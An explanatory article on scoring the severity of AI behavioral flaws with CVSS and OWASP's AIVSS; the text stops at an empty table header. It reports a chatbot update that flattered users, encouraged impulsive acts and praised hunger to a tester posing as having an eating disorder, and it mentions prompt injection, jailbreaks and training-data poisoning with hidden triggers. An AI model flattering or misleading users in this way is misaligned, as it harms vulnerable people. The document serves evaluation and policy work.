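# Severity scoring for behavioral flaws in AI models

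## What severity scores are for and what makes a behavioral flaw different

A severity score is a number or grade for how bad a flaw's consequences would be if it took effect. Security teams have scored software flaws since the mid-2000s, mostly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that runs from 0 to 10. Its designers had in mind software weaknesses that let an attacker read, change or block something. AI models can also go wrong with no attacker and no mistake in the code. A chatbot may flatter its users, deceive them or do more than anyone authorized, and it may do so only slightly but in a great many conversations. Whether a severity score can rate such a tendency matters in practice because organizations use scores to make decisions and can easily overlook a flaw that has none.

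Severity scores are most often used to decide what to fix first. Organizations cannot keep up with repairs, even for weaknesses that attackers are known to use. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the weaknesses on the US government's list of these, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

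Scores also affect what companies pay for. Many run a bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Google (2023) set out which AI problems its program would accept and tied the size of the reward to the severity of the attack scenario and the type of target. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pays up to $7,500 for high-severity reports of AI misuse that it can consistently reproduce.

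Another question is which problems to announce. The CVE program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) keeps the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds CVSS assessments to the published entries. According to the database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a problem should have an entry only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that someone can read data, alter it or put the system out of service. A chatbot that praises bad ideas doesn't obviously do any of these things, so on an ordinary reading it gets no entry and therefore no public score.

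### Severity, risk and priority

Suppose a weakness in common web-server software lets anyone who can connect to a machine take full control of it. A small shop runs the software on two machines. One hosts its public website. The other is in the back office and has no internet connection, and an employee uses it to test new page designs.

The severity is the same on both machines, since a successful attacker would gain full control of either. Risk combines severity with how likely and how widespread the harm is, so it is much lower for the back-office machine, which hardly anybody can reach. Priority is the repair's place in the shop's queue, and it also depends on factors such as whether criminals already use the weakness and whether the repair would take the website down on a busy Saturday. The shop may sensibly fix a milder weakness on the website before the more severe one in the back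 office.

The National Vulnerability Database, which publishes the scores, makes the same distinction. It warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk" and describes severity as one factor in deciding what to repair. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets repair deadlines for federal agencies, went further in *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive. It told agencies to begin with the weaknesses that attackers were known to use, because attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced that single test with four considerations: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the weakness, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Only the last is close to severity in the sense used here.

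Agencies have three days to repair a vulnerability that meets all four criteria. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be repaired that quickly and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The proportions may differ at other agencies. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section that keeps the list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects the three-day deadline to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it.

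### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

People who report problems with AI systems use several terms with overlapping meanings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, collects definitions of the four main terms. The table paraphrases these definitions and adds an invented example involving a pharmacy's chatbot.

| Term | Definition | Example |
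|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system | The chatbot tends to confirm whatever dose a customer suggests |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the word of safety engineers) | The pharmacy puts this chatbot on its website |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the word of security professionals, for threats to software) | Text hidden in a web page can make the chatbot reveal customers' records |
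| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations | A customer takes a wrong dose that the chatbot confirmed, and falls ill |

"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition and differ only in who uses them, but severity scoring systems developed around a narrower idea. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the CVE program's definition, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. From here on, "vulnerability" has this narrower sense of a security weakness that an attacker can exploit.

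The word "incident" is also more useful if it is reserved for events that have caused harm. If a policy violation were enough, a developer with a written rule against flattery would have to count every flattering reply as an incident, and the word would no longer distinguish the cases in which somebody was hurt.

Researchers disagree about what "flaw", the broadest term, means. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined. By that definition, a companion app built to flatter lonely people has no flaw when it flatters them. Longpre and colleagues' definition can still treat the flattery as a flaw, because it counts implicit policies as well as written ones, but then somebody has to say what the implicit policy is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves normative choices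 about how AI ought to behave.

### Dispositions and exploits

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs, without any one input being the cause. A behavioral flaw is an undesirable disposition. The main example below is sycophancy, in which the model tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Other examples are deception and acting beyond what the user authorized.

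An exploit is a method an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability, often a specially crafted input. A disposition such as sycophancy shows up without an attacker, usually in response to an honest question. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since attackers can also take advantage of dispositions. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, works because models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. Unlike sycophancy, though, prompt injection happens only when there is an attacker.

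A behavioral flaw also has no single triggering input for a reporter to send in. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of misses may not lead to a change in the code. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. They place AI problems on a spectrum from events that must not happen even once to billions of data points that are a problem only when taken together. A behavioral flaw is usually closer to the second end, and showing that it exists takes statistics.

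Bug bounties are better suited to flaws that recur reliably and can be fixed in discrete steps. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a program for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. A report of prompt injection must describe behavior that recurs at least half the time. A flaw outside the listed categories may earn a reward, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "discrete remediation steps". A tendency that appears in one conversation in a thousand, and that only retraining can remove, fits poorly with both the recurrence threshold and the remediation requirement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and alignment issues from its AI bounty because it considers the program the wrong format for them, and asks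 people to report problems with content through its products instead.

With ordinary software, one can also say whether an attack has succeeded, because the attacker either controls the server or does not. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. In sycophancy, for example, there is no sharp boundary between encouragement, flattery and endorsing a dangerous plan, so two careful readers may disagree about which responses are sycophantic.

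Unlike a server takeover, a behavioral flaw may be welcome to the user. Many people enjoy hearing that their business idea is brilliant, for example. When users like the behavior, the satisfaction ratings that a company would normally rely on for early warning can rise as the flaw gets worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, raised all of these difficulties. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*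 (2025), the longer of its two posts about the update.

OpenAI was less worried by the updated model's flattery than by its tendency to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger, urge them to act on impulse and reinforce their negative emotions. The company connected this tendency with mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied aphorisms in praise of hunger. This was not an incident in the strict sense, because the user was pretending, but the same reply to someone who was really ill might have led to one.

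In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It gave details of the training in a second post on May 2. After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made the effect worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory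 did so broadly.

The update had passed through several kinds of check before release, and OpenAI went through what each had shown:

- Automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception served more to follow progress than to stop a launch.
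- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some worried more about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had favorable numbers, but a few experienced people were uneasy. It went with the numbers and later called that the wrong decision. It also committed to treating problems with behavior, including deception and personality, as a reason to block a launch even when it could not measure them perfectly, which means deciding priority without a precise severity score.

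This account comes from OpenAI, which described its view of the causes as an early assessment, and outsiders have little means of checking it. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of AI services cannot readily see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Neither post includes figures for how often the April version was sycophantic or how many people were harmed, so anyone scoring the episode now has to assume both numbers.

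Developers now commonly test new models for sycophancy before release. They run the model through simulated conversations, often with a second model playing the user, and have a grader mark the replies for flattery or unearned agreement. The result is a rate or an average grade for the conversations the testers chose, so it can miss sycophancy that appears in other conversations.

A sycophantic reply is often harmless by itself, so we would learn little about the April update from scoring a single reply. The update's harm depended on how often such replies appeared across all ChatGPT conversations. It also depended on the user, because a reply that praises hunger could endanger some readers, even if others take it as a poor joke. The setting mattered too, because OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this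 had not been a primary focus. Finally, the harm depended on how the effects accumulated, both in one person who talked to the model day after day and across the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

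## How CVSS computes a score and what it does with a disposition

To compute a CVSS score, an analyst picks one of a few fixed values for each of eight properties of a weakness, and a formula turns the eight choices into a number from 0.0 to 10.0. This number, called the base score, describes the weakness apart from any particular installation. It does not depend on how many conversations go wrong or on how their effects add up. The base score is usually the only CVSS score that vendors and databases publish. FIRST, the US non-profit organization that owns the standard, publishes the formula and every weight in it, so anyone can check a score. The arithmetic below follows version 3.1. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table.

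### The eight base metrics

Four of the metrics describe how easy an attack is. The attack vector is how close the attacker has to get, ranging from anywhere on the internet (Network) to touching the machine (Physical). Attack complexity is High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and Low if the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. Privileges required is the access the attacker must already have. User interaction is whether someone other than the attacker has to do something, such as opening a file.

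Three metrics describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (which covers the trustworthiness of data as well as changes to it) and availability. The remaining metric, scope, is Changed if the damage crosses a security boundary, for example when an attacker breaks out of a sealed-off program into the surrounding operating system.

| Metric | Values and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
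| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.50 if scope is Changed) |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged or Changed; no weight, but it selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case across all the places a product might run, and to count only consequences they are confident an attacker could cause. Both instructions cause problems when applied to AI models.

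### The formula

The calculation has one part for damage and one for ease of attack:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                      if scope is Unchanged
               = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15   if scope is Changed

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score     = 0                                  if Impact is 0 or less; otherwise
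               = Impact + Exploitability            if scope is Unchanged
               = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)   if scope is Changed
```

The score cannot go above 10, and the analyst always rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1.

The impact sub-score (ISS) combines the three kinds of damage so that each further loss adds less than the one before. One High loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81, and three give 0.91. If scope is Unchanged, ease of attack contributes at most 3.9 points and damage at most 5.9, so the highest possible score is 9.8.

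A working group at FIRST set these weights by expert judgment rather than measurement. The group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched the sorting, accepting errors of up to half a point. The formula therefore reflects how security experts ranked software vulnerabilities, and its scores have no particular authority for anything outside the set they sorted.

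### Scoring the GPT-4o update

Suppose an analyst had to score the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Anyone could reach ChatGPT over the internet, so the attack vector is Network. The behavior needed no special conditions, which makes complexity Low, and using the service took no special access, which makes privileges None. A user had to type something and read the answer, so user interaction is Required. The effects did not cross into another computer system, so scope is Unchanged. In the standard's shorthand this is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U, and the ease-of-attack part comes to

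8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.

The flattery revealed no secrets and did not put ChatGPT out of service, so confidentiality and availability are both None, and the score depends on integrity.

| Integrity loss | ISS | Impact | Impact + exploitability | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | (not added) | 0.0 | None |
| Low | 0.22 | 1.412 | 4.248 | 4.3 | Medium |
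| High | 0.56 | 3.595 | 6.430 | 6.5 | Medium |

An analyst can defend each row using the text of the standard. FIRST explains integrity as "the trustworthiness and veracity of information", and a chatbot that calls a bad business plan brilliant has produced information that is neither trustworthy nor true, which supports a rating of at least Low. The rule about the reasonable worst case supports High, since a reply that praises hunger could seriously harm a reader with an eating disorder.

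But the definitions of the levels are narrower. Low means that an attacker can modify some data without controlling the result, and High means, for instance, that the attacker can modify any file the component protects. Both definitions concern harm to the "impacted component", which FIRST says may be a software application, a hardware device or a network resource. A reader with an eating disorder is none of these. Also, nobody tampered with ChatGPT's data, because OpenAI trained and released the model itself. A rating of None is probably the most faithful to the definitions, but it gives the update the same score as a flaw with no consequences.

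The missing attacker makes the other metrics uncertain too. If the user counts as the attacker, because the user's message sets off the behavior, then nobody else has to take part and user interaction becomes None. An analyst might also set complexity to High, on the grounds that a flattering reply appears in some conversations and not others and no one can produce it at will. The formula gives these results:

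| Reading | Integrity None | Integrity Low | Integrity High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is a bystander, and the behavior is repeatable | 0.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| The user is a bystander, and the behavior depends on chance | 0.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| The user is the attacker, and the behavior is repeatable | 0.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Analysts could therefore score the same model update anywhere from None to High, even if they agreed on every reply the model gave. No fact about the update would settle which score is right.

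The score rises most when damage goes from None to Low, because the formula adds the full ease-of-attack part once there is any damage at all. About two-thirds of the 4.3 therefore comes from how easily people could reach the flaw, and only a third from what it did to them. This is sensible for a server weakness, since easy access brings more attackers, but for the chatbot those points reflect little more than ChatGPT being a public website.

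The number of affected conversations has little effect on a CVSS score. An analyst could distinguish a model that gives one sycophantic reply in ten from a model that gives one in a million only through the attack complexity metric, which has two values. FIRST also places the number of customers and any threat to life outside the scope of CVSS, and leaves organizations to consider them separately.

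Version 3.1 allows two adjustments to a base score. The temporal adjustment reflects how well developed the attack code is, whether a fix exists and how sure analysts are of the facts. It can lower the score by at most about a fifth. OpenAI's return to the older model would count as an official fix, which has a factor of 0.95 and would lower a score of 4.3 to 4.1. A reduction this small suits software that thousands of customers must patch themselves. It makes less sense for a hosted model, because once the company replaces the flawed version, it is gone for everyone.

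The adjustment for place lets the organization that runs a system state how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the first row of the table with a Low integrity loss, a clinic that rates its need for integrity as High would get 5.0, and a joke-writing app that rates it Low would get 3.6. The clinic's score is rightly higher, but the adjustment only rescales damage that the analyst has already recognized. If the analyst chose None for integrity, the score is 0.0 for the clinic as well.

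### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps the 0 to 10 range and the rating names but increases the number of base metrics from eight to eleven. It removes the Scope metric, and analysts now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other affected systems. The user interaction metric distinguishes passive involvement, such as visiting a page, from active involvement, such as dismissing a warning or importing a file.

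A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from the way a system runs. For example, an attack may work only if two operations occur in the right order, so the attacker may have to try several times. This is the closest the base metrics come to a probability, but it is a poor fit for intermittent behavior because it too has only two values, None and Present. A flaw that appears in half of all conversations and one that appears in one in a thousand could both be scored Present.

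The route from metrics to score is also different. In place of weights, FIRST used expert rankings:

1. It sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups, called MacroVectors, whose members it considered about equally severe.
2. It asked experts to compare examples from the groups and used their answers to put all 270 in order.
3. Experts then decided where in this order low severity ends and medium begins, and so on up to critical, and FIRST spread the groups over the scores available in each band.
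4. To score a combination, a calculator looks up its group's score, which belongs to the group's most severe member. It then subtracts a little according to how far the combination falls below that member.

To find how much to subtract, the calculator takes each set of related metrics and finds the gap between the group's score and that of the next less severe group. It multiplies that gap by the fraction of the way down that the combination lies, then averages the results over the sets and rounds to one decimal place.

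This procedure makes it clearer than the old weights did that a score is a place in an expert ranking, but it is no better at scoring behavioral flaws. All 15 million combinations describe attacks on software systems, so the experts did not have to judge whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a leaking database. The new text on integrity may even make a flattering chatbot harder to score. FIRST keeps the phrase about trustworthiness and veracity but adds that integrity suffers when an attacker causes unauthorized modification of system data, which strengthens the case for rating the integrity impact None.

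Version 4.0 has values for physical injury. If an attack on a system could predictably hurt somebody, the organization using the system can set the integrity or availability impact on other systems to Safety, which ranks above High. FIRST takes the threshold from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard with four categories of harm: minor injuries at worst, major injuries to one or more people, the loss of one life, and the loss of several. Safety applies from major injuries upward, so the same value covers one major injury and several deaths.

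The reply in praise of hunger may meet its requirement for severity, because an eating disorder can kill. But the rules also require that someone exploit a technical vulnerability, with an effect on the system's integrity or availability, so the earlier argument about integrity applies here too. The injury must also be predictable. That may be true for a chatbot in an eating-disorder clinic, but it is harder to claim for a general assistant whose users are mostly well.

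Safety can affect a CVSS score only if the organization that uses the product adjusts the score, so published base scores never reflect it. The vendor may note a safety risk in an optional field, but FIRST specifies that optional fields don't affect the score. A hospital's security team can adjust the score for safety, but the hundreds of millions of people who talk to a chatbot at home have nobody to do this for them.

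Since version 3.1, CVSS has had a standard method for adding metrics. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST introduced it so that fields such as health care, privacy and car manufacturing could score factors outside the core standard while keeping the official metrics. Someone could use this method to add a sycophancy metric, but the official base score would not change.

### A score of 10.0 for a general weakness

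The GPT-4o update sits at or near the bottom of the scale because it is hard to find any damage of the kind CVSS measures. Researchers at the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that handles vulnerability reports, met the opposite problem. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) imagined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE entries like other vulnerabilities. Their main example was VU#425163, a notice the center had already published. It concerns classifiers (models that assign inputs to categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a model's errors in many small steps. An attacker who alters the input in the right way can make such a classifier give almost any wrong answer.

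Spring and colleagues worked through the version 3.1 metrics. An attacker could plausibly force a mistake over a network, with an automated attack, without an account and without anyone's help, so all four ease-of-attack metrics take their most severe values. The mistake could change the behavior of whatever contains the model, such as a car or a robot, so scope is Changed. Integrity is High because the model's output is wrong. Availability is also High because, in a reasonable worst case, a self-driving car changes lanes and crashes. With confidentiality at None, the formula produces about 10.4, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

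Much of that score comes from the classifier's use in a car. If the same classifier only sorts holiday photographs, scope is Unchanged and availability is None, and the score falls to 7.5. Spring and colleagues observed that a "reasonable" worst case is hard to define for an algorithm, because people can use an algorithm for almost anything. They thought that 10.0 was probably not a reasonable score, or was at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They could not tell whether the weakness was that severe or CVSS was the wrong tool for scoring it, but they suspected that CVSS was the wrong tool.

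A general-purpose chatbot has the same difficulty. It may write limericks for one person and advise another on stopping a medicine, and a rule that scores the worst case would give both uses the score for the medical advice. A hospital wants to know about that worst case. But a single base score has to suit both the hospital and the person who wants limericks, and a language model is so flexible that the two uses may have little in common.

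### Fifty-six attacks and three artificial raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models with each of four existing systems. The systems were CVSS, SSVC (a decision tree), DREAD (an average of five ratings) and the Risk Rating method of OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance. There were eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, attacks that extract a copy of the model and attacks that poison its training data.

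Scoring 56 attacks with four methods by hand would have taken experts months or longer, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) instead. They averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result, and checked the models' reasoning for mistakes. For DREAD and the OWASP method, they measured the spread of the ratings relative to their average. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, they measured how evenly the attacks were distributed over the available values.

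They found little variation between attacks and concluded that many of the factors, especially those with a short list of fixed values as in CVSS, are a poor fit for attacks on language models. The variation is small because many attacks received the same ratings on several factors. Across the black-box jailbreaks (in which the attacker cannot see inside the model), prompt injections and evasion attacks, all 24 have a Network attack vector and no availability loss, and 23 require no privileges. The eight evasion attacks, which disguise an input so that the model misjudges it, differ only in complexity, so each scores either 7.5 or 5.9.

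The final scores vary more than the individual metrics. Scores for the prompt injections range from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). So CVSS can separate some attacks on language models, but it does so with three or four of its eight metrics, and the rest hardly vary. Those remaining metrics would probably also hardly vary for behavioral flaws in hosted chatbots, which are all on the network and nearly all open to anyone with an account.

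The study is weaker evidence about the scoring systems than its size suggests, mainly because of the raters. Llama at first marked user interaction as Required because the attacker interacts with the model, but the metric concerns people other than the attacker. It changed its answer after a human explained the definition. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings until Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked for distinct evaluations, so some of the variation they found may be a response to that request. Averaging the ratings, however, pulls unusual ones toward the middle, which would reduce the variation between attacks even if the scoring systems were perfect.

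To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official ratings. The CVSS values matched exactly for seven, but the official ratings had been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training. The 56 attacks had no official ratings. Some of the scores also seem to contain errors. For three of the black-box jailbreaks, the listed scores are 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4, but applying FIRST's formula to the listed metric values gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7.

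Even if the ratings were flawless, low variation in the scores would not prove that a scoring system is bad, because many of these attacks may be about equally severe. Checking this would require comparing the scores with an independent measure of the harm each attack causes, which the study lacks. The study also covers only attacks, so the arithmetic for the GPT-4o update is so far better evidence than the 56 attacks on whether CVSS can distinguish a mildly sycophantic model from a dangerously sycophantic one.

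### Whether models should have CVE entries

Some security teams would say that dispositions shouldn't get a CVSS score at all. NVIDIA, which releases its own models, takes this view in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It divides proposed CVE entries for models into three groups. Some concern the software around a model and should be assigned to that software. Others concern tampering on the way to the customer, which companies can better handle by checking where a file came from. The rest concern statistical behaviors of the model, such as bias or a tendency to memorize training data, which NVIDIA does not consider vulnerabilities.

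NVIDIA compares malicious prompting to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them along. In the same way, NVIDIA argues, a model that responds badly to a malicious prompt is working as designed, and the application should have controlled access to the model or caught the prompt. An entry that only repeats that models are open to a known type of attack would give security teams nothing to fix.

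Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, makes a similar distinction in its procedures. It rates security flaws in the AI models it supplies as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Critical flaws are easy to exploit and let an attacker read, change or delete other users' data, or act on another user's behalf, without that user doing anything. Low flaws let an attacker poison a model through further training, so that it later generates wrong or malicious data. Red Hat classifies unexpected behavior as an AI safety issue rather than a security vulnerability if it does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability and falls outside the intended design in the model's documentation. Sycophancy therefore gets no rating on this scale.

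Careful analysts can score wrong answers very differently. Spring and colleagues gave a 10.0 to a weakness whose direct effect is that a model gives wrong answers. Red Hat rates a flaw Low if it lets an attacker corrupt a model into giving wrong answers. The two cases differ somewhat, since the first attack alters the input and the second alters the model. But most of the gap probably comes from whether the analyst considers only the model's output or also its effect on the car.

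NVIDIA's argument is persuasive for weaknesses that all models share. A CVE entry is useful because it tells people which version to replace, but every version of every classifier has the weakness in VU#425163. Spring and colleagues concluded that this weakness seemed to deserve an entry under the letter of the CVE rules in 2020. Several of them and their colleagues would still have preferred to list it as a general category of weakness, partly because nobody owns gradient descent and so nobody is responsible for fixing it.

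NVIDIA's argument works less well for the GPT-4o update. That flaw belonged to one version of one model from one company, and replacing the version removed it. With an identifier, people would have known exactly what to avoid. The comparison with SQL injection also fails, because there was no malicious input for an application to catch. OpenAI did try a remedy outside the model by changing the system prompt, but then withdrew the version anyway. NVIDIA's remaining argument is that a vulnerability must break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the CVE rules of 2020 were looser. As Spring and colleagues quote them, the rules set no strict definition and left most decisions to the organizations that assign the numbers. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, it had to count as one, so under such a rule OpenAI could have made the flaw a vulnerability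 by calling it one.

NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker poisons the training data so that a model behaves badly on a hidden trigger, the altered model may deserve a CVE entry, because it is a specific file that people can identify and stop using. But two chatbots could flatter their users in exactly the same way, one because a saboteur planted the tendency in the training data and the other because the developer accidentally produced it by rewarding answers that users liked. Under NVIDIA's test, the first might get a CVE entry and the second would not, although both do the same harm. The distinction is useful to someone looking for saboteurs, but it does not help a company decide whether to offer either chatbot to its customers.

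Cattell and colleagues, who advocate coordinated flaw disclosure, want a process parallel to CVE in which outsiders report AI flaws of any kind, including those that are not security weaknesses, and an independent panel helps settle disputes with the developer. They do not try to widen the CVE definition to cover sycophancy, so they can agree with NVIDIA that most model behavior does not belong in the CVE catalog. But NVIDIA leaves it to the people who build applications to deal with such behavior, while Cattell and colleagues think the public needs a record of the flaw itself.

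An informal record may not be enough, because much security work depends on CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE number for every entry. Commercial scanners also match installed software against CVE numbers. A flaw without one can therefore be missing from a security team's list of things to fix, even if researchers know it well. A separate catalog of AI flaws would have to become part of security teams' routine, and it would need its own way of ranking entries, since many would have a CVSS base score of 0.0.

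## How OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System works and what it measures

OWASP develops the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for organizations that run AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals and act through tools such as email, databases or a command line. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adds points according to how much freedom and reach the agent has. It can therefore give a score above zero to a flaw that CVSS scores at 0.0, so sycophancy could get a rating. But the added points depend on how the developer built the product, and an honest model in the same product would get the same number.

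OWASP published version 0.5 for comment in 2025 and planned to release version 1.0 next. Instead, it released version 0.8 after receiving more than 1,000 public comments. Ken Huang, one of the project's five leaders, announced the release on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). No later version seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the arithmetic below follows version 0.8.

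### From a CVSS score to an AIVSS score

The analyst first calculates a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP does not accept version 3.1 scores, because version 4.0 rates damage to other systems separately and a compromised agent often damages the systems it connects to. The analyst then rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
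| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools such as cloud or database control |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language for questions and look-ups | Ordinary language directly drives tools and planning |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
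| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Can take on different roles at will |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

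The formula combines these ratings with the base score:

```
Uplift = (10 − Base) × (Factor sum ÷ 10) × Threat multiplier

AIVSS  = (Base + Uplift) × Mitigation factor
```

The first term, 10 minus the base score, is the most the uplift can add, and the factor sum determines how much of that it adds. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working exploit, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, which OWASP sets close to 1.00 because an attack on an agent is often written in ordinary language, and attackers can have other agents turn a published description into a working attack.

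The mitigation factor defaults to 1.00, which means weak or no protection. It is 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection tested under real conditions. The analyst rounds the result to the nearest tenth. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

OWASP explains the system's purpose with the example of a SQL injection flaw with a base score of 8.0. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. If the reporting tool rates 0 on every factor, its score stays at 8.0. An agent with a factor sum of 9, for example, would score 8 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 9.7, which is Critical.

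Some rearranging makes the behavior of the formula easier to follow. Let *k* be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation,

```
AIVSS = (1 − k) × Base + k × 10
```

The score is thus a weighted average of the base score and 10, and the base score's weight falls as the agent becomes more capable. With a factor sum of 9, *k* is 0.873, so the base score has a weight of 13%. In this agent, a flaw with a base score of 4.0 would score 9.2 and one with a base score of 8.0 would score 9.7, and both would be rated Critical.

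Mitigation multiplies the whole score, so no flaw in an agent with strong protection can score above 6.7. Strong mitigation can therefore take the result well below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls that score the "baseline risk floor". One of OWASP's examples has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, and strong protection would reduce the AIVSS score to 6.6. OWASP set the lowest mitigation value by agreement among the designers and describes it as provisional until organizations report how well their protections work.

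### The ten published examples

OWASP scored one example for each of its ten categories of agent risk, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
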